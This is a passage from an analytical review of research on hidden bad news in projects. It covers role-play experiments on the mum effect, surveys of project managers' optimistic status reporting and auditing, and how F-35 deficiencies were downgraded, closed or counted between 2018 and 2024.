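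Park also found that participants who rated themselves as more moral, for example by saying that they would never cheat on their taxes, were more willing to report. He found no significant effect of a general willingness to talk to people, and he advised managers not to recruit talkative staff in the hope of hearing more bad news. The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks, because the estimated direct effects of morality and talkativeness were both 0.15, and the estimate for talkativeness was only less precise.

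### Whose fault it is, and how much time is left

Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, studied how blame and time affect the reporting of bad news. An earlier version in Park's dissertation gives the details. The researchers recruited 192 undergraduates from an introductory information systems course and excluded those who misunderstood the scenario or did not finish the questionnaire, leaving 159. On average, the participants were 23 years old and had 2.6 years of work experience.

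Participants read that their company had promised a customer a two-module system, and that they had found major defects in one of the modules. In one version, an outside vendor had written the faulty module and was contractually responsible for any delay, so the participant would not be blamed. In the other, the participant was responsible for it. The researchers also varied the delivery date, which was either one month away, with a delay likely unless somebody fixed the defects soon, or twelve months away, with no particular urgency.

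Participants were more willing to report when the vendor was at fault. Blame affected their willingness directly, and also indirectly by strengthening the judgement that somebody should report the problem. Incentive theory would predict this, since the scenario warned that anyone found responsible for a delay could lose their job.

The dissertation's scale for perceived fault runs from 1 for low responsibility to 7 for high, and the coefficients linking it to reporting are positive. Read literally, these figures would mean that people reported more when the fault was their own. Park's text and the published abstract both state the opposite, so he probably reversed the scale before fitting the model. The average willingness to report in each group would show which reading is correct, but the chapter doesn't give it.

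Greater time urgency made participants more willing to report, but only indirectly, by strengthening their judgement that somebody should report (a coefficient of 0.22) and their sense that the duty was theirs (0.12, barely significant). Park found no direct effect. He thought urgency might push people in opposite directions, with some hurrying to find a repair before telling anyone and others giving up and reporting at once.

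The effect of urgency is also small. Moving the delivery date from twelve months away to one month away raised perceived urgency by about 1.3 points. Multiplying the coefficients along each route implies willingness then rises by about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. The same calculation for blame gives nearly 0.6 points, if the paper's assumed direction for that effect is correct.

The result has two possible explanations, which the experiment cannot separate. Managers may hide defects they expect to repair in time, since someone with twelve months has a much better chance of a quiet repair than someone with one. But participants with twelve months also read that there was little risk of a delay, so they may simply have thought the news less important. The participants also only read about a deadline, at their leisure, and a tired engineer three days before a milestone may behave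 quite differently. Park and colleagues suggest that managers could encourage reports by stressing how little time remains to correct defects before delivery. Managers who try this should monitor the effect, since a deadline that also threatens somebody's bonus gives that person a reason to stay silent.

Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, ran a role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea to study the role of "face", a person's standing in the eyes of others, which people in the two countries tend to view differently. They gave some participants an opportunity to shift the blame for a project's trouble. This made the Americans significantly more willing to report the trouble, but its effect on the Koreans was not statistically significant. Without the opportunity, the two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to report.

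A significant result in the United States and a non-significant one in South Korea do not show that blame matters only in the United States, because the two effects may be quite close in size. That would take a test of the difference between them. The American result agrees with the later vendor experiment, and together they suggest a practical problem for approvers. If people report a contractor's defects more readily than their own, a register may make the contractor's work look worse by comparison than it is. Park and colleagues propose careful monitoring of vendors as a remedy, but this would bring in more reports of the kind people already make fairly willingly.

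### Whether the boss punishes it, and whether it will come out anyway

Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Reporting bad news about software projects*, ran matching experiments in the United States and Singapore. They varied the organisational climate (whether a person who reports bad news can expect reward or punishment) and what they called information asymmetry (whether the person could keep the news hidden over time). People were more willing to report a problem when they expected a reward, and less willing when they could hide it. Climate had a stronger effect in the United States, and being able to hide the problem had a stronger effect in Singapore.

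Tan and colleagues attributed the difference to American individualism and Singaporean collectivism. They may be right, but the countries also differ in many other ways, including their labour laws and schools, and comparing only two countries can't show which difference is responsible. For an approver, the more useful finding is that both factors seem to matter. Even if a manager promises not to punish bad news, staff may report less of it than they should if they think a defect will never come to light. Giving someone outside the team access to the test records would make defects harder to hide, even if the fear of punishment proved harder to fix.

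Park and Keil (2009), in *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, studied what creates a bad climate for reporting. They wrote eight scenarios that varied three features of a company. The worse versions of these features were senior managers who made decisions centrally and had no formal channel for criticism from below, individual managers who reacted badly to criticism, and top managers who differed from their staff in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Each strengthened participants' impression that speaking up would be pointless or dangerous, and made them less willing to report. The first is probably the easiest for a company to change.

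People who are willing to report a problem may still stop after one attempt. In *Will They Report It?*, Sajeev and Crnkovic (2012) gave a similar test to software engineering postgraduates, mostly from Europe and Asia. The participants were very likely to tell their immediate supervisor about a critical problem, but undecided about going higher if the supervisor ignored the report. Neither region nor work experience, which 70 percent of them had, made a significant difference. With fewer than about 40 participants, though, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

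An approver usually sits several levels above that supervisor, so a warning may go no further if the supervisor doesn't listen. Researchers call this the "deaf effect". In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), participants played the person receiving the warning. They were willing to scale back the project when they thought the message was relevant, and their view of its relevance depended largely on the reporter's credibility and gender. A tester whom managers don't take seriously may therefore report a defect promptly and accurately without the approver ever learning of it.

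### What role play can and cannot show

These experiments assign scenarios to participants at random, which is a major strength. If participants who read about a vendor's mistake are more willing to report it than those who read about a mistake of their own, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the change in the scenario caused the difference. Surveys and defect registers rarely allow such a conclusion, because managers who work with vendors differ from other managers in many ways.

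The experiments cannot show how often people at work hide bad news. In the vendor experiment, average willingness to report the defect was about 5.2 out of 7, but nobody knows what share of people who choose 5 on a questionnaire would actually tell their boss. The researchers also decided how serious the defect was and how clearly participants understood it, and the average would have been different with a vaguer defect or a more frightening boss.

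Using students as participants casts less doubt on the direction of an effect than on its size. A 23-year-old student can understand that a boss dislikes bad news, but she has no mortgage that depends on that boss and hasn't spent ten years learning which warnings her colleagues regret giving. These differences could easily change the size of an effect, and perhaps its direction when two motives conflict, as they do under time pressure.

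A more serious weakness is that participants only said what they would do. Telling a researcher that one would report a lethal bug is easy and makes a good impression. Park made the answers anonymous to reduce the temptation to look good, and he acknowledged that participants might not behave as they had indicated. The postcard experiment avoided this problem because the finders didn't know that anyone was studying them. Researchers could run a comparable experiment for software by hiring people for a week's work, planting a defect in the code, paying a bonus for finishing on time and counting how many people mention the defect.

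Park's participants could only report to the boss or stay silent. In a real project, as he pointed out, people could also work overtime on a repair, enlist a colleague or approach the vendor. They could also write "amber" in a status report when they believed the status was "red". The experiments therefore provide more evidence about silence than about optimistic bias. They also provide little evidence about the mum effect in the strict sense, because no participant in Park's scenarios had good news to report for comparison. A 2014 review of status reporting in MIT Sloan Management Review cited the experiments by Smith and Tan and their colleagues, so part of the evidence behind such advice to managers comes from role play.

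The evidence is thinnest for physical safety, because most of these scenarios concern late or faulty business software. In the radiation scenario, the participant knows that the bug is real, roughly how many patients it would kill, and that somebody else caused it. By contrast, engineers arguing over a truck's brake may have three failures in forty restarts, a theory about cold weather, and a colleague who thinks the tester made a mistake. An engineer in that position can stay quiet without deciding to hide anything, because she can tell herself that she has nothing definite to report yet. An experiment could test this by varying how certain the participant is that the defect exists while keeping the possible injury the same.

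## Surveys and records of project managers' reports

Researchers have mostly asked managers how often they write reports at work that they don't believe, because role play can't show this. In one case, they also interviewed the auditors who read the reports.

### How often managers shade their reports

In *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied 56 experienced software project managers and concluded that managers bias their reports 60 percent of the time, an often repeated figure. They also concluded that the bias is optimistic more than twice as often as it is pessimistic. More than 40 percent of all reports would then be rosier than the manager's own view, fewer than 20 percent would be gloomier, and the other 40 percent would match it.

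Later accounts differ on how the researchers got this figure. The 2014 review in MIT Sloan Management Review says they "reviewed the records" of the 56 managers, and *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* mentions bias in over 60 percent of "the reports examined". Both descriptions suggest that someone checked actual reports. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) are more specific in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*. They say the work grew out of a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, who also explained in an open-ended survey question why they slanted reports.

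Mark Keil co-wrote the original study, the review and the more specific account, so the more specific account is probably the most reliable. If that account is right, the 60 percent figure is an estimate based largely on what managers said, rather than a count of biased reports, and it applies only to high-risk projects, a limit the review omits. Managers may have forgotten or excused some of the bias in their own reports, which would make the true figure higher. Even if each of the 56 managers had supplied one report chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

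An approver who sees a green report should not assume a 40 percent chance of optimistic bias. The invented table below shows 100 reports, of which 40 are shaded upward by one colour and 20 are shaded downward.

| Manager's private view | Reported green | Reported amber | Reported red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Amber | 30 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
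| Total | 50 | 45 | 5 | 100 |

Here 30 of the 50 green reports, or 60 percent, come from managers who privately think amber. The share is higher than 40 percent because optimists report amber projects as green, while pessimists report some green projects as worse than they are. The approver also sees only 5 projects reported as red, though managers privately consider 15 to be red. The numbers would look better if the projects were healthier, and much better if most shading were too slight to change a colour, as when a manager thinks a job is 75 percent done and reports 80. The 60 percent figure measures only how often managers shade their reports, not how much harm the shading does.

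### The manager and the executive

A much larger survey looked at whom managers shade their reports for. Iacovou, Thompson and Smith, three of the researchers behind the 2014 review, published it in 2009 with answers from 561 project managers. They separated optimistic from pessimistic bias and asked about five features of the manager's relationship with the executive in charge of the project:

- how much power the executive has, for example over the manager's career;
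- how far the manager trusts the executive;
- how well the executive communicates;
- how familiar the executive is with software development;
- whether the two belong to the same organisation.

The first three features were directly linked to biased reporting. Managers were more likely to give overly optimistic reports to an executive who could affect their careers, and they misreported more when they trusted the executive less. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, they were also more truthful when they thought the executive was candid with them. The last two features mattered only through other factors. For example, a manager might find it easier to trust an executive who understands software.

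The survey also linked optimistic bias to poorer reporting, and poorer reporting to worse project performance. The first link is almost true by definition. The second is more interesting, but the causation could be reversed, since a manager whose project is going well has no bad news to hide. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the biased reporting or the project's problems came first.

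Another difficulty is that the same manager gave both answers in each comparison, which produces an error called shared-method bias. A manager who is fed up with her job may give low marks to the executive, the project and her own reports, even if the three are unrelated. If a mood like this accounts for a fifth of the variation in the answers to each of two otherwise unrelated questions, those answers will show a correlation of 0.2.

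Iacovou, Smith and Thompson (2005), in *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, separately surveyed people who send status reports and people who receive them. In both surveys, better reporting went with better results for the work and for the people doing it, so the link isn't just a product of how senders like to see themselves. Receivers also linked better reporting to benefits for the organisation. But a satisfied executive may well rate both the reports and the project generously. It would be better to compare one person's account of the reporting with another's account of how the same project turned out.

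### The climate in the office

A manager who is honest with an executive can still mislead him if her own team has misled her. In *The Impact of Organizational Ethical Climate on Reporting Behaviors in Information Systems*, Smith, Thompson and Iacovou (2006) studied how team members report to their managers. They mailed 500 questionnaires to people working on state government projects in the eastern United States and got 228 usable replies.

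Part of the questionnaire measured "ethical climate", meaning what people in an organisation generally treat as a good reason for a decision. The researchers expected three climates to matter: self-interested, where people look out for themselves; rule-bound, where they follow procedures and professional codes; and team-spirited, where they consider what is good for everyone. The researchers also asked how often respondents altered their reports to fit the project manager's expectations, withheld useful information or left out facts about the project's status.

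People admitted to more misreporting if they saw their workplace as self-interested (standardised coefficient 0.30) and less if they saw it as rule-bound (−0.15). Workplace climate explained 10 percent of the variation in admitted misreporting, leaving most of it unexplained.

Team spirit had no significant effect on misreporting once the analysis accounted for self-interest, which surprised the researchers. It had a correlation of −0.14 with misreporting and −0.62 with self-interest. Because the two measures overlap so much, team spirit explains little of the misreporting that self-interest doesn't already explain. Team spirit may still be useful, since an organisation that builds it might become less self-interested and so get more honest reports.

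The questions about misreporting followed a note telling respondents that it is sometimes necessary to withhold information or change it before passing it on. This probably made admissions easier, but it also left room for people to count ordinary summarising as misreporting. None of the questions asked whether the changes made the project look better, so the survey measures altered reporting in general, not optimistic bias. The state auditor and an executive from the respondent's own organisation signed the covering letter. Smith and colleagues thought this endorsement had helped the response rate, but it may also have discouraged frank answers, despite a promise of anonymity.

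Shared-method bias could also explain part of these results, because someone who slants her reports has a motive to believe that everyone around her is selfish. The 2009 journal version, *The Impact of Ethical Climate on Project Status Misreporting*, reports the same findings from the same 228 respondents, so it adds no independent support.

### Auditors as a remedy

If staff shade their reports, an obvious answer is to have somebody check them. Keil and colleagues tested this in a US state whose oversight board reviewed every large government computer project each month. The state controller could not release money to a project without the board's certification. The researchers chose nine of the 37 projects then under oversight and interviewed 95 people, including staff, contractors, users, board members and the board's auditors.

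When the study began, the board rated eight of the nine projects green and one yellow. The researchers found misreporting in eight of them. Some examples:

| Project | What the managers did | What the auditors did |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge maintenance database | Reported delays without explaining them, while the vendor received half its budget for a tenth of the functions | Threatened an external audit at the agency's expense, after which the reporting changed |
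| Geographical data system | Met release dates by quietly cutting functions | Asked many questions, some of them in an open meeting |
| Budgeting system | Reported the project complete with about $150,000 of work unfinished, and moved that work into phases too small for the board to oversee | Gave the reports little scrutiny |
| Machinery repair system | Labelled $500,000 as the cost of data records and spent part of it on hardware and training | Believed that the managers had hidden nothing |
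| Court administration system | Listed a training plan that could not meet the deadline, but did not mark it as a risk | Missed the problem |

Several of these reports contained no false statements. The court project's supervisor told the interviewers that the numbers were there for anyone who looked. The budgeting project's managers gave unfinished work a new name, which is close to reclassifying it.

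The auditors knew the reports left things out. Two of them rated their confidence in the reports from 33 projects over two months, and their ratings averaged about 68 percent and never reached 100. They generally put more effort into the reports they trusted less, but the two projects they trusted least got only medium effort in both months. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, though some auditors did say they refused to keep going back and forth with managers they thought were withholding information.

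Monthly reporting also let managers delay reporting problems they hoped to fix quickly. One auditor described the usual thinking as "I can overcome this problem, so I won't report it this month". Auditors often added a further delay by noting a concern in one report and changing the project's colour only if the next report did not address it, so a project could have at least 30 days' warning before it turned yellow.

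Staff became more guarded when they thought the scrutiny was unfair or did not help their project. They complained about answering questions in front of as many as 50 people, and about seeing other agencies praised for things that had got them into trouble. On the largest project, a statewide public safety system, the resentment dated from an earlier project that the agency had built without the board's approval. During one visit, an auditor asked the project manager if he had a schedule showing which counties would get the system next. He knew the order but not the dates, and answered "no". The state's chief technology officer then called the agency, and the agency's head soon complained that the team had no schedule.

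Keil and colleagues saw the full cycle of distrust, in which evasion and scrutiny reinforce each other, in five of the nine projects. They are inconsistent about the other four: in one passage they report parts of the cycle in all of them, but in another they exclude a large project to replace an agency's administrative software. That project was the only one with no misreporting, which the researchers credit to a discussion in which its staff and the auditors agreed on what the reports should contain. The auditors had angered the managers by insisting on attending their monthly meetings, so clear expectations may matter more than friendliness, though one project is weak evidence for that.

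Even in this case, honest reporting did not lead to a useful colour rating. The project's budget had started at $26 million and its managers expected to spend $100 million, but the board rated it green both overall and on budget. The board regularly allowed projects to restate their milestones, so green may have meant only that a project was keeping to its latest plan.

The study is good evidence that auditing doesn't end misreporting, but weaker evidence that auditing makes it worse. The board audited all nine projects, so the researchers had no unaudited ones for comparison, and the same managers might have hidden even more from a board that never checked. The threat of an external audit did improve the reports on the bridge database, and the researchers present the idea that heavy auditing breeds misreporting as a proposition for others to test. Their proposed remedies, such as telling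 each side about the other's tactics or rotating staff between projects and auditing, are also untested. The auditors had a list of more than 100 checks, which they asked the researchers to keep secret because they feared managers would tailor their reports to it.

### Fourteen studies from one circle of researchers

The 2014 review draws on these surveys, the nine-project study and several experiments to reach five conclusions:

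1. Executives can't rely on staff to report accurately or to speak up about problems. The main support is the 60 percent estimate by Snow and colleagues, together with the experiment by Park, Im and Keil on vendors and deadlines.
2. People misreport for many reasons, including temperament, the climate at work and national culture. This rests on the ethical climate survey, on an unpublished extension of it that found more misreporting among risk-takers and ambitious staff, and on the experiments in Singapore and South Korea.
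3. An aggressive audit team can't make up for misreporting. The evidence is the nine-project study.
4. Putting a senior executive in charge may increase misreporting. Here the review relies on the survey of 561 managers and on a study by Keil, Tiwana and colleagues, in which members of the Project Management Institute considered a hypothetical failing project and were less willing to be truthful if a senior manager had championed it.
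5. Executives often ignore bad news when they get it. The support comes from Iacovou's doctoral research on three failed Canadian projects, from Keil and Robey's interviews with auditors, and from the "deaf effect" experiment, which had 60 students.

The fourth conclusion goes further than its evidence. The survey compared more and less powerful executives, not projects with and without one, and organisations tend to give their most powerful executives the biggest and riskiest projects. A survey of 91 professionals on government systems, catalogued under the names Anandasivam and Premm, found more biased reporting on large and important projects. Some of the bias that seems to come from fear of a powerful executive could therefore come from the size of the project. The same survey found more bias on projects that lacked controls, which is a reason not to read the third conclusion as advice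 to stop checking.

The five conclusions also have less independent support than a count of 14 studies suggests. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compensate For Overoptimistic Project Leaders*, at least one of the review's four authors took part in each study, over about 15 years. Any blind spot in their questions could therefore affect the whole series. Outside checks matter, as Petter and colleagues showed when they failed to reproduce part of one early experiment.

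The data are also getting old. The 60 percent estimate dates from 2007, and many software teams now record defects in shared online trackers that executives can open. This ought to make hiding a defect harder, though managers can still argue about how serious it is. *The Silent Treatment in IT Projects* (Korzaan and Brooks, 2015), a somewhat newer study, found that the penalty people expected for reporting still predicted how inclined they were to report a project's status. The effect held for both sexes and was stronger for men. Because the study measured inclinations and not reports, it can't show whether managers now shade fewer reports than in 2007.

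## The F-35 defect register

Surveys depend on what managers remember and are willing to admit. A defect register depends less on memory and candor, because engineers record each defect when they find it. The register for the US military's F-35 fighter is unusually well documented. Congress's auditor, the Pentagon's test office and several journalists have published figures from it since 2018. Most of these figures are totals, however, so it's hard to learn much about repairs from them.

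### Who writes a report and who ranks it

Test engineers write a report on each flaw they find in F-35 test flights and recommend a severity category. The testing agencies, the military services and the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for the Pentagon, then agree on the category that goes into the register. This account comes from *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to “Complete” Development* by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had obtained the minutes of a meeting at which officials changed many of the categories.

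At that meeting, on 4 June 2018, the Deficiency Review Board moved 19 deficiencies from Category 1, the more serious category, to Category 2. Ten of them had no plan for a correction. In a few cases the board followed the test engineers' advice. For the rest, POGO found no evidence in the minutes that the flaws were less serious than the engineers had thought. The board made three of the changes "per direction from" the programme's director of engineering, who did not attend the meeting but whose deputy chaired it.

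POGO lists 26 people who attended. Eleven belonged to the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Board and, in POGO's view, had the most reason to want the programme finished quickly. Another 11 were development testers from two bases who, according to POGO's sources, effectively worked for the programme office too. Only three came from the team that tests the aircraft in realistic combat conditions, and the most senior of them was a major. One officer represented Air Force combat units, and nobody represented Navy or Marine Corps pilots. The people who would fly with the flaws had very little say, although a head count doesn't show who argued for what.

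One of the 19 flaws was in the transponder, a radio device that identifies the aircraft to ground controllers. It failed to switch to an emergency signal when the pilot ejected, so hours could pass before anyone knew of a crash. Another flaw prevented pilots from checking the target coordinates stored in a guided bomb, which could endanger troops who call for an air strike close to their own position. Testers had rated both flaws "high" within Category 1. The board moved both to Category 2, and POGO saw no plan to correct either.

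A third downgrade looks more reasonable. It concerned the emergency hook on the Air Force version, which damaged the aircraft when it swung upward. The testing sites agreed to the lower category, and the board asked for cost data to help it decide what counts as "major damage".

The phrase "no plan to correct" could mean that officials had decided never to repair a flaw, or only that they had not yet planned the repair. POGO writes that ten flaws had no plan in place, but that there was no indication whether plans existed for the flaw involving bomb coordinates. An entry in the minutes such as "will not repair" or "plan due in October" would have made clear which was meant.

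### What can happen to a report

A deficiency with no plan for a correction stays open in the register, at least at first. The downgrade takes it off the short list of serious problems that senior officials are most likely to read. Published cases show several other outcomes, which affect the counts differently:

| Outcome | Example | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| The programme office closes the report as eliminated or sufficiently corrected | Five Category 1 deficiencies in 2019–20 | The total falls |
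| The programme office downgrades it after a partial fix | Erratic handling in extreme manoeuvres | Category 1 falls, the total doesn't |
| The board downgrades it with no plan to correct it | The transponder's missing emergency signal | Category 1 falls, the total doesn't |
| It stays open until engineers can test a repair | Painful spikes in cockpit pressure | None |
| It stays open for good because a repair would cost too much | Some low-priority reports | None |
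| It stays open although the part meets its specification | A radar that searches too narrow a strip of sea | None |

"Sufficiently corrected" leaves room for judgement, so a closed report may describe a flaw that somebody could still notice. The radar report is open even though the radar does everything the contract requires, because the Navy wants it to search a wider area. Reading the total as a count of broken parts would therefore overstate the trouble in some places and understate it in others.

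### The counts from 2018 to 2023

According to POGO, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 111 open Category 1 and 855 open Category 2 deficiencies in January 2018. Later totals come from the programme office and from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reports on the aircraft every year. Time published DOT&E's 2019 figures, and Capaccio (2023), a Bloomberg reporter, obtained the programme office's totals.

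| Date | Open in total | In Category 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 966 | 111 | GAO, cited by POGO |
| November 2019 | 873 | 13 | Test office, reported by Time |
| 2 October 2020 | 871 | 10 | DOT&E |
| September 2021 | 845 | not given | Programme office, reported by Capaccio |
| 2022 | 864 | 8 | Programme office, reported by Capaccio |
| February 2023 | 831 | 5 | Programme office, reported by Capaccio |

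Over these five years, the number of Category 1 defects in the register fell by 95 percent and the total by 14 percent. Neither figure shows how many defects the programme repaired, because new reports kept arriving while others closed or changed category.

The June 2018 meeting shows how a category count can improve without any repairs. The board's 19 downgrades alone would have cut January's count of Category 1 defects from 111 to 92 and raised the Category 2 count from 855 to 874, leaving the total at 966.

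The total can also stay almost unchanged while the programme repairs defects. It fell by two between November 2019 and October 2020, although the programme put fixes for 19 deficiencies into a single software version in that time. If all 19 fixes worked and the two totals cover the same kinds of deficiency, at least 17 new reports must have been added. DOT&E describes some of them, reporting that operational testers found two more Category 1 deficiencies and six others after the programme released that software to combat units in July 2020.

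The test office has given the same explanation for the flat total several times. According to Bloomberg's *Lockheed F-35’s Tally of Flaws Tops 800 as ‘New Issues’ Surface*, its acting head told a House subcommittee that the number had not improved much "because testing continues to discover new issues". DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2022 adds that some new reports concerned functions that had stopped working. A later software version can bring back a flaw after an engineer has honestly closed the report on it, and the flaw then gets a new number.

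More thorough testing also finds more flaws, so a rising total may reflect better testing, and a programme could lower its total by testing less. Judging repairs would require at least the number of reports opened, closed and downgraded in each period, and the number of closures that followed a successful retest.

### How thirteen became seven

One small group of deficiencies has enough published detail to count how many were closed, downgraded or left open. In June 2019 Defense News described 13 Category 1 deficiencies. By April 2020, according to a breakdown Defense News obtained from the programme office, the programme had closed five of them, downgraded five and left three open. Four new ones brought the total to seven.

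The Category 1 count fell from 13 to seven, a drop of almost half. But four new problems had joined the original 13, and only five of those 17 had been closed. The other 12 were still open in one category or the other, just one fewer than at the start. The count would have fallen to seven whether the ten problems that left Category 1 had all been fully repaired or had all been downgraded with no work done.

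The starting figure of 13 was slightly out of date. Defense News later learned that the programme office had downgraded one of the defects, a handling problem in the Navy version, on 28 May 2019, before the article that listed it as Category 1. The office downgraded the same problem in the Marine Corps version on 8 July. Both versions pitched and rolled unpredictably in very steep manoeuvres, such as a pilot might use to avoid a missile. New software gave pilots a clearer cue about the wing's angle to the airflow, which let them control the manoeuvre better. The improvement depends on the pilot using the cue under fire.

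The other downgrades differed a good deal. One concerned a logistics computer that lost track of parts, so a worn part could go unnoticed until it grounded an aircraft. The programme office downgraded this defect in January 2020 because two years of work on the data had made the errors rarer and smaller. Another concerned foreign governments' fear that the same computer revealed their flight operations to the United States. A new tool gave them more control over what they sent.

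The fifth was a single loss of thrust while a Marine Corps jet hovered to land on a ship on a hot day. The programme office said that software updates and changed procedures had restored the engine to its original specified performance, but it downgraded the report instead of closing it. If the fix worked and the office kept the report open because the fault was hard to reproduce, its caution was reasonable, but the register made the aircraft look slightly worse than it was.

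In April 2020 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, told Defense News that it expected all the remaining deficiencies "to be downgraded or closed this year". The company was counting both downgrading and closing as success, though they are very different outcomes. That October the test office counted ten Category 1 deficiencies, three more than in April.

### The programme's case for downgrades

Neither the programme office nor Lockheed Martin ever answered POGO's questions about the June 2018 meeting. The office's later statements do make a serious case that a deficiency's category should change when engineers make the flaw less dangerous, because severity depends on what the flaw can do now. If a board refused to downgrade anything before a complete repair, its list would mix urgent hazards with flaws that pilots can already manage, and would be less useful to senior officials.

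Testers sometimes recommend downgrades, as they did for a few of the 19, and the board should not overrule them just to keep a number high. The programme office also told Defense News that a repair can wait because the solution is complex or because no test aircraft is free to check it. The cockpit pressure problem, which had left two pilots with ear and sinus pain for months, fits this explanation. Lockheed Martin had a remedy that worked in the laboratory, but nobody had yet tried it in flight.

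Cost also affects which defects get fixed, because the services fund repairs in order of priority while also paying for new capabilities. The programme office said that some low-priority flaws will probably never be repaired because they affect operations too little to justify the expense. This is sensible for minor annoyances, and saying so openly is better than leaving the reports marked as pending forever. But each decision not to repair should record who made it and why, because the same justification could be used to leave the transponder unrepaired.

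Brigadier General David Abba, who led the Air Force's F-35 integration office, argued that every weapon system has open deficiencies and that a requirement sets a cutoff on a gradual scale. An aircraft that misses the cutoff by half a degree may fly just as well as one that meets it. He cares about how severe the deficiencies are and whether government and industry have a sound process for sorting them.

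Few engineers would disagree with him. But his argument makes it more important that deficiencies are sorted correctly, and outsiders can't check whether they were. The programme office gave only a few basic statements about how it had resolved or downgraded the five deficiencies, because the details were classified. It may have had good evidence for each decision. The June 2018 minutes are more troubling. They were a record for insiders, so there was less need to keep the reasons secret, but POGO found none in them for most of the changes.

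### Do downgrades cluster before milestones?

According to POGO, Pentagon rules require a programme to resolve all critical deficiencies before it goes beyond low-rate production, unless the approver grants an exception. A programme facing a deadline therefore has a motive to downgrade critical deficiencies, since doing so could remove the need for either a repair or an exception.

The June 2018 board met about 15 weeks before the planned start of operational testing on 15 September. POGO thought the downgrades were probably an attempt to avoid missing another deadline and breaking a budget cap. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits an innocent one, since engineers naturally review old reports before a big test. The fit also depends on the milestone. POGO expected the development phase to end that September, but DOT&E later dated its end to April 2018, so the board may have met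 after that milestone. Formal operational testing did not begin until December.

That one meeting also doesn't account for most of the fall in Category 1 defects. The count dropped by 98 between January 2018 and November 2019, and the board's 19 downgrades were about a fifth of that. The rest of the drop could have come from repairs, downgrades or both. Defense News gives exact dates for only three later downgrades, two in mid-2019 and one in January 2020, which is too few to show a pattern.

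The register itself could probably answer the question. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* charts the open and closed deficiencies in both categories from the start of testing to November 2020, so somebody kept a record of them over time. An investigator would need these details for each report:

- the date and category of the original report, and the category that the tester recommended;
- the date of every later change, who proposed it and what new evidence they had;
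- the date and result of any retest;
- the reason for closing the report;
- the milestones that the programme was expecting on each of those dates.

The last item matters because the F-35's milestone dates kept changing. People react to the deadline they expect, so when analyzing the June meeting, the investigator should use the test's expected start date of September 2018, even though the test began in December.

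She could then compare how often the board downgraded open Category 1 deficiencies in the three months before an expected milestone with how often it did so at other times. She should separate downgrades that followed new test results from those that didn't. If repairs and downgrades that followed new test results both became more common before a milestone, people were probably just working harder. If only downgrades without new test results became more common, deadline pressure would be a much better explanation.

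Downgrading deficiencies in batches makes the comparison harder. In an invented example, a programme downgrades 60 deficiencies in three years and has two milestones. The three-month periods before the milestones cover about 17 percent of the time, so about ten downgrades would fall in them by chance. If a single meeting in one of those periods downgraded 19 deficiencies, the number would rise to about 26, even if the other 41 were spread evenly. This would look like strong evidence of clustering, but the excess would come from one meeting. The investigator should count meetings as well as deficiencies, and would want data from several milestones or programmes.

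She could also check whether unsupported downgrades made just before a milestone returned to Category 1 more often than other downgrades, or led to more incidents. If they did, the board had probably been too generous; otherwise, the programme office would have a strong reply to its critics.

### An independent test office as a check

DOT&E reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, and its staff gain nothing when the programme meets a deadline. Its reports and the programme's statements often describe the same aircraft very differently:

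| Subject | Programme office | Test office |
|---|---|---|
| Open deficiencies | 831 in February 2023, down from 864 in 2022 | No significant decrease since development ended in 2018 |
| Readiness | 64.2 percent of the fleet could fly at least one mission on several days in February 2024 | 51 percent of US aircraft available on average in the year to September 2023 |
| Production quality | 63 percent fewer faults slipping past factory checks in 2023 than in 2016 | A Marine Corps squadron still found a series of them in new aircraft in fiscal year 2024 |

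These statements may all be true. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) described the February readiness figures to Congress as a glimpse of what was possible and accepted that a few good days were not enough. The 51 percent figure, from DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2023, counts aircraft away for major repairs as unavailable. The mission capable rate excludes those aircraft, so the definitions explain part of the gap. Still, an approver who heard only about the best days of one month would have a poor idea of readiness over the year.

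In Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*, the programme office complained that DOT&E, the test office, "highlights shortcomings without adequately addressing the corrective actions" the programme office had taken. It made a similar complaint years earlier, under Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, when Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted its view that a test report held "no surprises" and that the problems were "manageable". The objection has some force, since the annual reports cover failures more fully than repairs. But DOT&E does report progress. Its report for 2024 includes the 63 percent improvement shown in the table and credits the programme office for it.

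The two sides can also work together well. In September 2023 the programme certified a combat simulator with 65 known deficiencies for operational testing. DOT&E examined how the team would work around them, judged that the tests would still be adequate, and let them proceed. The number of deficiencies, the workarounds and the decision are all on record, as they should be when a risk is accepted.

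In February 2024, DOT&E delivered a classified report on those tests to inform the Pentagon's decision on full-rate production, which the Pentagon approved on 12 March. In an annex on newer software, DOT&E (2024) assessed combat effectiveness from tests of two versions already in service. Testers were by then trying the next version, but they stopped in the same month, citing two critical Category 1 deficiencies and poor stability. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2024 records four more Category 1 reports on that version between March and May. The approval may have been reasonable for the older configuration, but serious flaws in the newest software were only beginning to be reported.

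The decision also came after nearly thirteen years of production, when the US services already had more than 600 aircraft. Refusing to sign would have had little effect on those aircraft.

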